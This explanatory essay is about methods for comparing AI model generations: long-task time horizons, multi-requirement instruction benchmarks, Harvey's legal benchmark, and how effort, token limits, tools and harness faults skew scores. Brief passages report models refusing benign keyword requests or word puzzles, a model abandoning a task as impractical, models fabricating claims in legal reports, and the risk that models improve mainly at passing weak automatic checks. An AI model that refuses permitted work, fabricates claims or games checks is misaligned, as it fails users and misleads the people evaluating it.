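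At that speed, a set of tasks soon becomes too easy. Testers can locate the 50% point precisely only if the model fails a good number of long tasks. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. Two models that attempt the same tasks share much of this uncertainty, so a direct comparison is more precise than such a wide range suggests.

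New long tasks are expensive because people have to do them first. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people each do 50 tasks of 32 hours would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the work of writing the tasks.

Paying for more human attempts doesn't solve every problem. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, so those people's results no longer show how much room for improvement is left.

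Work that depends on judgement is harder still to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues, however, find progress on hard-to-score tasks. An evaluator who tests only long tasks with automatic scoring can't tell how much of a gain extends to long tasks without a clear right answer, and should therefore claim a gain only on the kind of task tested.

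### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) studies tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. It estimates how long each task would have taken a person and how often the agents completed it on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | +23 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | +22 |

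The success rate rose by almost the same number of points for the shorter and longer tasks, with an interaction of −1. The ratios alone may suggest a gain concentrated in long tasks, because the rate doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones. Both groups of tasks are also long compared with a chat, so neither is a good control. Tasks of a few minutes would be a better one.

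The type of work made a larger difference than the length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates for broader groups of tasks between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. These rates don't measure improvement. For example, agents may have been almost as good at monitoring training runs in March.

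Because success rates depend so much on the type of task, a change in the mix of tasks can look like progress. Suppose that in March a fifth of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were serving code. At the success rates above, agents would complete 0.2 × 79 + 0.8 × 25 = 36% of them. If half of October's tasks were monitoring, the same agents would complete 52%, a rise of 16 points without any improvement. The real mix is surely more varied, but Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the actual rise may reflect which tasks researchers chose to delegate. Researchers could also have handed over harder work as they came to trust the agents, in which case the figures would understate the progress. Running the October agents on a saved sample of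 March tasks would show how much the agents themselves had improved.

If METR's average slope applied to these tasks, the two rises would correspond to a horizon that doubles every three to four months, about as fast as METR's own. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a much less favourable conclusion from OpenAI's data by estimating the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. His adjusted estimate is 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. A forecast based on benchmarks would put the OpenAI figure 33 times higher. He also finds that the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

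The two calculations cover different months and different parts of the curve. Agents may have improved mainly on tasks of several hours while remaining unreliable on short ones, which would be an unusual example of a gain limited to some tasks. A shift in what researchers delegate could produce the same pattern. Part of the gap between 16 minutes and the benchmark forecast arises because METR uses professionals who are new to each task for comparison, and an expert who knows the project may finish it up to ten times faster.

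### Scoring the result or the steps

An evaluator can score a long task by its final result or give partial credit for the steps along the way. The choice affects which improvements are visible. Here are two invented improvements on tasks of 100 independent steps:

| Accuracy per step, old → new | Gain with credit for each step | Whole tasks completed, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| 90% → 97% | +7.0 points | 0% → 5% |
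| 99% → 99.9% | +0.9 points | 37% → 90% |

Scoring only the final result barely shows the improvement in the first row, because both models still fail nearly every task. The improvement in the second row is hard to see with partial credit, even though one model usually fails the tasks and the other usually succeeds. The ProgramBench scores in the previous section are a kind of partial credit, since they give the share of hidden checks passed. But someone who wants to replace a program needs to know how many of the new programs passed every check.

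Partial credit also requires a decision about what counts as a correct step. Sinha and colleagues count a step as correct if the model makes the right change to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. Suppose a model has to add 12, −5 and 30, and it gives running totals of 12, 8 and 38 instead of 12, 7 and 37. The second step is wrong, but the third is correct because 8 + 30 = 38. They count a task as completed only if the model made no mistakes, so this one would not count.

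| Model's totals | Correct steps | Final total | Free of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 7, 37 | 3 of 3 | Right | Yes |
| 12, 8, 38 | 2 of 3 | Wrong | No |
| 12, 8, 37 | 1 of 3 | Right | No |

In the last row, the model made a mistake and then corrected it. Its answer is right, but it gets the lowest score for steps because going from 8 to 37 isn't adding 30. A new model that had learned to correct itself could look worse than the old one by this measure. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring gives no credit for self-correction.

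Less artificial tasks often have more than one good route, and an agent shouldn't lose points for skipping an unnecessary step. It is safer to give credit for intermediate results that any successful route must produce, such as a database that loads or a program that compiles. These milestones should be spread over the whole task. If most of them come early, nearly every model reaches them and the scores hardly differ.

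Software that checks the final result may accept work that a person would reject, and METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. If a new model has become better mainly at passing automatic checks, its scores will rise most on the tasks where the checks are weakest. A reviewer can catch this by reading a sample of the long tasks each model passed, without knowing which model did which, though this is slow.

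For each length in a graded series, it makes sense to report the share of tasks completed, the share of milestones reached, and the step at which the first uncorrected mistake occurred. If different models tend to make that mistake at the same step of a task, the evaluator should examine that step before drawing conclusions about length, because the step may be hard in itself or its instructions may be wrong.

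## Testing for improvements that appear only under many constraints

A constrained task is one whose answer must meet several checkable requirements at once. For example, a company's assistant may have to keep every press release under 300 words, give three product names exactly, avoid the word "revolutionary" and follow a house style set at the start of the conversation. Each requirement is another chance to fail, like each step of a long task, so two models that both do well with one requirement can differ a lot with twenty.

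Agents often work under long lists of requirements. Many software projects keep a file of standing instructions, such as AGENTS.md, which a coding agent reads at the start of every session. Liu, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents*, cite a survey of 1,867 projects in which these files more than doubled in size over their lifetime.

### Building the series

In a graded series, both models get the same request with 1, 5, 10, 50 or more requirements. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* gives an example with four requirements, each of which software can check. The model must write a short essay about renewable energy without the letter "e", in exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, using no word longer than eight letters, and including "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

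The requirements at every length should come from the same list, because some are much harder than others. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested GPT-4o with one requirement at a time. The model always added a title when asked, but met a requirement about character counts only 62% of the time. If the ten-requirement version happens to include a larger share of counting requirements, it will be harder for a reason other than the number of requirements. Drawing many random shorter lists from the longest one prevents this, because each requirement then makes up about the same share of the total at every length.

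A longer list of constraints also makes the prompt longer, so the evaluator can pad the prompts that have shorter lists with background text to match their length. Rules that don't apply to the task are unsuitable as padding, because Liu and colleagues found that irrelevant rules from real instruction files made models follow the relevant ones less reliably.

### From 500 keywords to 5,000

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a series of tests with up to 500 requirements of a single kind. Each requirement is an exact word, such as "customer" or "revenue", that the model must include in a business report. Software counts how many of the words appear. The best of the 20 models tested included 68% of the words when there were 500.

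A year later, Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents, repeated the test. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports similar curves for three of the original models, within 3 percentage points of the original results on short lists and about 10 at 500 words. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the lists. The table combines Arize's results with the descriptions of the 2025 curves in Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026).

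| Model | What happens as the list grows |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout | Exponential decline, steepest at the start |
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 | Steady decline |
| o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Almost no omissions up to a critical length, then a fast and erratic decline |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Omissions begin at about 750 words, and nearly half are missing at 2,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About half the words are missing at 5,000 |
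| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Very few omissions up to 5,000, then often little or no report |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% of words included up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000 |

The older models that Arize retested began to omit words only when asked to include more than about 100. Testing only up to 50 words would have shown almost no difference between the two generations, and even a test of up to 500 would have shown no difference among the new models. There is little reason to stop early, since the whole experiment cost $209.

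Some failures on the longest lists were unrelated to keeping track of words. Opus 4.7 refused many requests, apparently because a safety filter reacted to certain combinations of words, which longer lists were more likely to contain. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its output limit on reasoning. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and explained that the request was impractical. As with long inputs, an evaluator should count refusals and unfinished answers separately.

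In a year, models became about ten times better at including keywords. Arize concludes that they improved this much at following instructions, but that probably doesn't hold for instructions in general. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* tested GPT-5.5 on lists of 1 to 12 mixed requirements. Given seven requirements, GPT-5.5 met all of them less than half the time. The 15 models in that study met requirements to include certain words 80% of the time, compared with 43% for the average requirement. A model can include a word at any point, but it has to keep track of a sentence count or a rule about word order until the end.

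Kutomanov proposes a more uniform unit of difficulty, a rule that replaces one word with another. The model copies a meaningless text while applying a set of these rules, and software checks every replacement. A model's capacity is the number of rules it can follow at a chosen success rate. GPT-4o mini could follow about 37 rules with 95% of replacements correct, but only about half as many when every word in the text needed replacing. Measuring capacity would make two models easy to compare, but so far Kutomanov has published a capacity only for GPT-4o mini, which is a small, old model.

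### Scoring each requirement or the whole answer

An evaluator can report the share of requirements met or the share of answers that meet all of them. The second score can make a general improvement look as if it appears only in tasks with many requirements. Suppose that an old model meets each requirement 95% of the time and a new one 98%, regardless of how many requirements the task has. By the formula for repeated success in the previous section, the share of perfect answers rises by 3 percentage points with one requirement and by 29 with fifty. If the new model were specifically better at handling long lists, its lead on individual requirements would grow as the list got longer.

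Here are both scores for some of the models tested on 1 to 12 mixed requirements:

| Model | Requirements met | Answers that met all |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.6% | 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.4% | 22.4% |

The first score rose by 11.4 points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, and the second rose by 18.0. The number of requirements at which fewer than half of answers were perfect rose from three to six. However, this result depends on the token limit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens instead of 16,384, Opus 4.7 ranked tenth of the 15 models instead of second, well below Opus 4.6.

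Gemini Flash-Lite met more of the requirements than Gemini Pro, but Pro wrote more perfect answers. When a model's two scores are as close as Pro's or DeepSeek's, many of its failures probably affected whole answers, because the model ran out of tokens or put its answer in the wrong place. With a larger token limit, DeepSeek's share of perfect answers fell below half at five requirements instead of three. The gap between the two scores is also narrower for every model because a list of twelve requirements counts twelve times in the first column and once in the second.

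When a prompt contains a long list of rules, few answers follow all of them, so only the score for each rule can show an improvement. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules covering things like length, wording and number of paragraphs. By 80 rules, no model gave a perfect answer in any of the four layouts tested. Even a model that followed each rule 95% of the time would follow all 80 only about 2% of the time.

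Scores also depend on how the answers are checked. Kutomanov reports that in the ten-requirement test from *When Instructions Multiply*, a language model judge rated 65.7% of the answers perfect, while software checks passed only 21.3%. Software can also miss failures. In the test of mixed requirements, 82% of the answers that passed a requirement to include code blocks contained empty ones. Someone should therefore read a sample of the passing answers for each requirement.

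### The Legal Agent Benchmark

Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, built the Legal Agent Benchmark to resemble the work that a law firm partner gives an associate. One task is to review the contracts of a company for sale, find the clauses that a change of owner would trigger, and write a report for the deal team. A language model judges the report against criteria written by experts. The median task has 56 criteria, and Harvey counts a task as passed only if the report meets all of them.

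In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 met 93.7% of the criteria but passed only 23.6% of the tasks. Both figures are averages over five runs of 1,235 tasks. If every criterion had the same chance of success and failures were independent, the expected pass rate for the median task would be much lower:

**0.937^56 ≈ 3%**

Variation in the number of criteria, from 23 to 194 per task, can't explain the difference, since even a task with 23 would pass only about 22% of the time if its criteria failed independently. Failures must therefore be concentrated in some tasks. For instance, an agent that overlooks one contract may fail every criterion that depends on it. In the test of mixed requirements, by contrast, failures within an answer were nearly independent, except where two requirements depended on the same feature, such as the number of sentences.

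Harvey also ran Opus 5 on a set of held-out tasks, which it keeps private. The set covers the same areas of law in similar proportions, but the results were very different:

| Tasks | Criteria met | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Public, run by Anthropic | 93.7% | 23.6% |
| Held-out, run by Harvey | 94.1% | 11.7% |

Chance is unlikely to explain Opus 5's lower pass rate on the held-out set. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports 120 held-out tasks, so Opus 5 passed about 14. At the public rate it would have passed about 28, and a result as low as 14 would occur roughly once in a thousand times.

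Errors in the criteria explain part of the gap. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports that Harvey later removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the held-out set. If each was in a different task, 14% of the tasks were impossible to pass. That would reduce a pass rate of 23.6% to about 20%, but it would reduce the percentage of criteria met by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

The judging also differed. Anthropic used only Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge, while Harvey averages the verdicts of judges from several model families (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*). Because a report must meet every criterion to pass, a small difference in strictness can change the pass rate substantially. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of the criteria a report meets, a perfect report with 56 criteria passes only 57% of the time, which would lower a pass rate of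 23.6% to about 13%.

Anthropic also used its own version of the harness, which had fewer tools than Harvey's. Seeing the public tasks in training could also have helped Opus 5, but then it would probably have met more of the criteria on those tasks, and it met slightly fewer. The judges and the faulty criteria seem the most likely main causes. Running Harvey's harness and judges on a sample of the public tasks would show how much of the gap comes from the tasks themselves.

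Because of this gap, a comparison of two models has to use the same tasks, harness and judges. In May, Harvey's results on the held-out tasks were 4.2% for Opus 4.6 and 7.1% for Opus 4.7. Comparing that 7.1% with Anthropic's 23.6% for Opus 5 would suggest a gain of 16.5 points, but the gain on the held-out tasks was 4.6 points.

Models that meet nearly the same share of criteria can pass very different shares of tasks. In the November results from Vals AI, GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% of the criteria and passed 16.3% of the tasks, while Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% and passed 27.1%. Meta's Muse Wonder Full met 96.1% and passed 23.3%.

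That order changes if a report fails for including a made-up claim that would mislead the reader on an important point. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives such a report no credit, even if it meets every criterion. On this version, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 15.0% of tasks and Muse Wonder Full 13.1%. Muse Wonder Full still met more of the criteria, but it made about ten times as many such claims. Artificial Analysis also reports how often a model missed no more than one or two criteria. This near-pass rate is less sensitive to a single faulty criterion than the pass rate, and more demanding than the share of criteria met.

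None of these results shows whether a model has improved specifically at handling many requirements. To test this, an evaluator could compare the share of criteria met by an old and a new model on the tasks with the fewest criteria and on those with the most. A larger gain on the tasks with the most criteria would still be hard to interpret, because those tasks may simply involve more work. The agent also sees only a short request, not the list of criteria, so a higher score may mean that it is better at guessing what a lawyer would expect.

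### Familiar and unfamiliar requirements

IFEval, released in 2023, made it common to use software to check whether a model followed instructions. It has about 500 prompts and 25 types of requirement, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning "AI" at least three times. It soon became too easy. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik et al., 2025) notes that even very small models, with 2 billion parameters, were scoring over 80%.

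IFBench tests the suspicion that models had learned IFEval's 25 types of requirement rather than how to follow instructions in general. Its 300 prompts combine real user requests that had never been public with 58 new types of requirement, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%.

Pyatkin and colleagues then trained a small open model, Tülu 3, to follow IFEval's types and 29 others, none of which appear in IFBench.

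| Test | Before | After | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (types used in training) | 81.1 | 92.2 | +11.1 | 59% |
| IFBench (new types) | 25.5 | 44.6 | +19.1 | 26% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general quality of answers) | 33.5 | 21.3 | −12.2 | – |

The improvement carried over to new types of requirement. Scores rose by more points on these than on IFEval's familiar types, but IFEval had much less room for improvement, and training removed a larger share of the errors there. The variety of the training mattered, since adding more of IFEval's types to it had less effect on IFBench than on IFEval.

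Scores on AlpacaEval 2 may have fallen because models trained in this way tend to follow constraints even when this makes the answer worse. For example, when asked for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, they usually follow the rule but write a poor recipe, while many other models write a good recipe that breaks the rule. A test of how well models follow constraints should therefore also score how well they do the underlying task.

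IFBench has at most two requirements per prompt and IFEval at most three, so neither can reveal a gain that appears only with long lists of requirements. They are more useful for choosing which requirements to include in a series of prompts with progressively longer lists. If a new model's lead on long lists disappears when the lists contain unfamiliar types of requirement, the model has probably learned the familiar types rather than how to handle many requirements. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists IFBench as an additional test, outside the nine in its main index.

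### Requirements from earlier in the conversation

Models also stop following some earlier requirements as a conversation goes on. Kutomanov describes Multi-IF, a test that adds one requirement in the second turn and another in the third, while the earlier ones still apply. OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 87.7% in the first turn to 70.7% in the third. In MMMT-IF, a similar test with up to 20 turns, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised scores by 22 points on average.

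The evaluator runs each conversation twice, once with the requirements scattered through it and once, as a control, with all of them repeated at the end. If the new model's lead is much larger in the scattered version, the model has become better at finding or remembering requirements. If the lead is the same in both, the model has become better at meeting them.

MultiChallenge, from the data company Scale AI, separates four skills that a long conversation requires. Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* defines them as follows:

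- **Instruction retention:** following an instruction from the first turn throughout the conversation.
- **Inference memory:** using details from earlier turns without a reminder, such as leaving nuts out of a dessert for a user who can't eat them.
- **Versioned editing:** revising a text over several rounds of changes.
- **Self-coherence:** staying consistent with earlier replies instead of simply agreeing with the user.

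Gupta and Siegel (2026), in *MultiChallenge Update*, report that models have improved most at instruction retention and inference memory, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 82%. Versioned editing remained hard, with an average score of about 38.5% and a best score of 57.5%. All of the top ten models scored above that average on each of the other three skills.

The overall score can hide such differences. GPT-5 Thinking scored 63.2% and its successor, GPT-5.1 Thinking, scored 63.4%, each give or take about 2 points. The successor may be no better at anything, or it may be better at remembering instructions and worse at editing. An evaluator would need both models' scores for each skill to tell which is true.

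MultiChallenge is also a poor way to compare some older models with their successors. It includes only items that at least three models had failed, out of a group of six that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Like sorting items by the old model's failures, this exaggerates the improvement from those six models to later ones. In March 2026 Scale changed the judge and revised 54 items, so scores from before and after that date aren't comparable.

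## Setting reasoning effort, token limits and tools

In the test of mixed requirements, a lower token limit alone moved Claude Opus 4.7 from second place to tenth. Token limits are a particular problem when looking for improvements confined to some kinds of task, because they rarely affect short tasks but often determine the result on long ones.

Suppose each model may use at most 16,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer together. Short questions take about 2,000 tokens, so the limit doesn't affect them. Long tasks take the old model 12,000 tokens and the new one 20,000, because the new model checks its work. The new model therefore runs out of tokens on tasks it could have solved, and the evaluator records a loss on long tasks instead of a gain. If the old model needed 20,000 tokens and the new one 12,000, the same limit would create a gain that appeared only on long tasks and disappeared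 when the limit was raised to 32,000.

Reasoning effort, time limits and tools can distort a comparison in the same way.

### Why did Opus 4.7 do worse on MRCR?

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. The blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces the company's scores for MRCR, the test in which a model must copy one of eight similar replies from a long conversation, and for two tests in which it must fix real software. The GraphWalks scores come from Anthropic's May system card.

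| Test | Opus 4.6 (old) | Opus 4.7 (new) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, 256,000 tokens | 91.9 | 59.2 | −32.7 |
| MRCR, 1 million tokens | 78.3 | 32.2 | −46.1 |
| GraphWalks BFS, 256,000 tokens | 61.1 | 76.9 | +15.8 |
| GraphWalks parents, 256,000 tokens | 95.4 | 93.6 | −1.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 80.8 | 87.6 | +6.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software) | 53.4 | 64.3 | +10.9 |

The MRCR scores for Opus 4.6 come from runs with a fixed thinking budget of up to 64,000 tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed this option from Opus 4.7. The new model has only adaptive thinking, in which the amount of reasoning varies with the task, and users can adjust it only through an effort setting that runs from low to max.

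Mowshowitz blames the missing budget for the fall, and there is some evidence that Opus 4.7 reasons less. With both models at maximum effort, Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.7 used 35% fewer output tokens across a set of benchmarks. Its new tokenizer also splits the same text into up to 1.35 times as many tokens, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, so the amount of text it wrote may have fallen by about half. Anthropic also says there that Opus 4.7 thinks more at high effort, but mainly in the later turns of agent work, whereas MRCR asks for a single answer.

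The loss of the fixed budget can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic had also tested Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking at maximum effort, and it scored 93.0% at 256,000 tokens and 76.0% at 1 million, almost the same as with the fixed budget. Either Opus 4.7 reasons much less than Opus 4.6 in the same mode, or its reasoning helps it less on this task.

Opus 4.7 is unlikely to have become worse at handling long inputs in general, since it did much better on BFS and equalled Opus 4.6 on Artificial Analysis's own long-context test. Refusals could have contributed. Mowshowitz quotes a tester who found that Opus 4.7 refused their word puzzles more than half the time. If it had refused 36% of the MRCR items at 256,000 tokens and matched Opus 4.6 on the rest, it would have scored about 59%.

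Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote that the company kept MRCR in the system card "for scientific honesty" but was phasing it out. He said that the test piles up distractors to trick the model, which isn't how people use long inputs, and that Anthropic cares more about applied work than about retrieving hidden text. These reasons explain why Anthropic gives the test little weight, but not why the score fell. A company also has an obvious motive to drop a test on which its new model does badly. Anthropic had already left MRCR out of the system card for Mythos Preview, but that card came out only about a week earlier.

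Four measurements would help to separate lost ability from less thinking:

1. Record how many reasoning tokens each model spends on each MRCR item, and count refusals separately.
2. Lower the effort of Opus 4.6 until it spends as few tokens as Opus 4.7. (Nobody can make Opus 4.7 spend a fixed 64,000, so the adjustment has to go this way.) If Opus 4.6 then scores about 59%, less thinking is enough to explain the fall. If it still scores about 90%, Opus 4.7 has become worse at the task.
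3. Raise the effort of Opus 4.7 step by step, and also ask it in the prompt to think carefully. A score that is still climbing at the highest setting suggests that more reasoning would help.
4. Run both models on conversations of 8,000 tokens. If Opus 4.7 is far behind there too, the length of the input isn't the main problem.

Within a single run, comparing items on which a model reasoned for a long time with items on which it reasoned briefly would be misleading. Models tend to reason longer on harder items, so long reasoning could appear to lower the score.

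Slight evidence suggests that adaptive thinking is compatible with good results. Uzar (2026), who reports results for the Context Arena leaderboard, ranked Opus 4.8 at maximum reasoning second on an eight-request version of MRCR. But that ranking covers only inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and Opus 4.7's low scores were on longer inputs.

Opus 4.7 was probably the worse choice for a user whose work resembles MRCR, whatever caused its lower score. The cause matters more to someone who wants to know what the model can do, or whether a different setting could restore the earlier performance.

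### Gains that depend on effort or token limits

Changing the effort setting can alter a score by more than a new release does. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* gives these results for Opus 4.7:

| Effort | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 43.0% | 48.4% | 53.2% | 55.4% | 54.7% |

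The score rose by 12.4 points from low to extra-high effort, but by only 3.2 points from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 at maximum effort. The score was 0.7 points lower at maximum effort than at extra-high, but chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 1 point with this many questions, so the drop is weak evidence for the blog post's conclusion that maximum effort is worse.

People can easily compare models at different effort levels without noticing. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it also raised the default effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, to extra-high. A programmer who switched models and left the settings alone would have credited the new model with any benefit of the extra reasoning.

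More effort can also help one model and harm another. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500, and its score is the final bank balance. Anthropic reports these balances:

| Effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Opus 4.8 is behind in both rows, but the gap is nearly four times as large at maximum effort. Opus 4.6 finished with $8,018 at high effort. Opus 4.7 finished with $2,919 more than that at maximum effort, but at high effort it did no better than Opus 4.6. One simulated year contains thousands of decisions, so balances may vary a lot between runs.

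A limit on total tokens mainly affects the hardest tasks. Anthropic tested this on BrowseComp, the benchmark of obscure facts on the web, by varying the total number of tokens an agent could use before it had to answer. The agents used context compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary so that an agent can continue beyond its context window. On most questions, they finished well within the limit. On very hard ones, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens helped Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 substantially but didn't help the older Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who set the limit at 1 million tokens would have underestimated the Opus models' lead on long searches.

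Changing the limit may even reverse the order of two models. On DeepSearchQA, which asks for complete lists of answers that take many searches to find, Opus 4.6 first led Opus 4.7 by 91.3% to 89.1%. For its May system card, Anthropic reran both with a budget of 1 million tokens and no compaction. Opus 4.6 fell to 88.7% and Opus 4.7 scored 89.4%. The later scores each have a margin of error of 1.8 points, so Opus 4.7's lead could be chance, but Opus 4.6 clearly has less of an advantage when it can't continue for as long.

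### Gains that appear only with tools

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 on BenchCAD, a computer-aided design benchmark, by 0.09 without tools and by 0.30 with them. Testing only without tools would have shown less than a third of the gain measured with tools.

Tools also widened the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on image tasks, but they don't always have this effect. The table gives gains in percentage points from two of Anthropic's system cards. The tool crops images in the first three rows and runs Python code in the last two.

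| Test | Models | Gain without tool | Gain with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigQA (figures in biology papers) | Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | +1.4 | +8.9 |
| CharXiv (charts in scientific papers) | Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 |
| MMMU-Pro (college questions with images) | Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | +3.2 | +3.4 |
| ChartMuseum (charts from many sources) | Opus 4.7 → 4.8 | +5.5 | +3.8 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (finding buttons on a screen) | Opus 4.7 → 4.8 | +2.8 | +0.3 |

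On FigQA, cropping raised Opus 4.5's score by 12.8 points and Opus 4.6's by 20.3. Most of the improvement between the two models was therefore in how well they used the tool, for example in choosing which part of a figure to enlarge. In the last row, both models scored almost the same with the Python tool, possibly because it made up for a weakness in the older model.

If an evaluation provides tools for its long tasks but not for its short ones, an improvement in using tools will look like an improvement on long tasks. Both categories should therefore have the same tools, even if the short tasks rarely need them. Running the long tasks once without tools is also useful because it shows how much of the gain remains.

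### Faults in the harness

The harness is the software that gives a model its tasks and tools and collects its answers. In OSWorld-Verified, an agent uses a mouse and keyboard to do 361 computer tasks, such as editing a document. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it had been understating its models' scores on this benchmark. The harness had limited each turn to 16,000 tokens, and its tool for zooming in on the screen had a bug. Anthropic raised the limit to 128,000 tokens, fixed the bug and reran the older models.

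Opus 4.7 scored 82.8% after the correction, up from 77.9%. Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%, a gain of 0.6 points over Opus 4.7. If Anthropic had kept the old score, the gain would have looked like 5.5 points. Because the company made both changes together, the scores don't show how much the token limit mattered by itself.

Another fault affected GDP.pdf, a test that uses PDF documents. According to Anthropic, the harness had cut long PDFs short. Because models don't receive the full documents, a fault like this can hide an improvement on long PDFs without changing the results on short ones.

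Changes to a benchmark can have a similar effect on comparisons over time. MCP-Atlas tests whether agents can find and combine the right tools. In February, Anthropic reported 59.5% for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. By May the model's score was 76.8%, probably in large part because Scale AI, which runs the benchmark, had introduced a budget of 100 tool calls and a new judge. Opus 4.7 scored 79.1% under the new rules, a gain of 2.3 points over Opus 4.6. Using the February score for Opus 4.6 would have made the gain look like 19.6 points.

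The effect of a time limit is easy to overlook because it depends on the servers as well as the model. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, stops each task after a fixed time. Anthropic points out that an agent on a slower server completes fewer steps within that time. A new model could therefore seem worse at long tasks because its servers are busy in the week of its release.

### Running the comparison

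1. Run both models on the long and the short items at three or more effort levels, including the lowest and the highest.
2. Set the token and time limits so high that few runs reach them, and record the tokens, time and cost of every run. If a model uses no more reasoning tokens at maximum effort than at low effort, check whether the setting reached the model, because a service that passes requests on to the developer may drop it.
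3. Plot score against cost for each model, with one chart for long items and one for short.
4. Read the transcripts of runs that ended at a limit, gave no answer or ended in a refusal, and count them by model and category. If 6% of the new model's long answers were cut off and none of the old model's were, the true gain could be up to 6 points larger.
5. Rerun the old model after every change to the harness, the tools or the judge.

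Testing the harness on a model with a known score also helps. For the launch of Opus 5.5, Anthropic ran the older Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench-Science and got 29.0%, compared with 30.0% on the public leaderboard. This rules out a large fault but not a moderate one, because the standard error (how much a score varies by chance) was 3.5 to 5 points.

### Equal settings, equal cost or each model's best

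There are three reasonable ways to choose the settings for a comparison, and each answers a different question.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Both models at the same settings | What changes if a user switches models and leaves everything else alone? |
| Both models at the same cost | Which model does more for the same money? |
| Each model at its best setting | What is the most that each model can do? |

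The answers can differ widely. Here are invented scores for long tasks, with the cost per task:

| Effort | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% for $1 | 41% for $2 |
| Medium | 42% for $2 | 55% for $4 |
| High | 54% for $4 | 67% for $8 |
| Max | 66% for $8 | 68% for $16 |

Suppose an old and a new model both answer 85% of short questions correctly at every setting. When both run at medium effort, the new model scores 13 points higher on long tasks, so its gain is confined to those tasks. But when both spend $4 or $8 per task, the new model is only 1 point ahead, and at $2 it is 1 point behind. When each model runs at its best setting, the new one leads by 2 points and costs twice as much. Nearly all of the gain at equal settings comes from longer reasoning, which users of the old model could have had by raising its effort setting.

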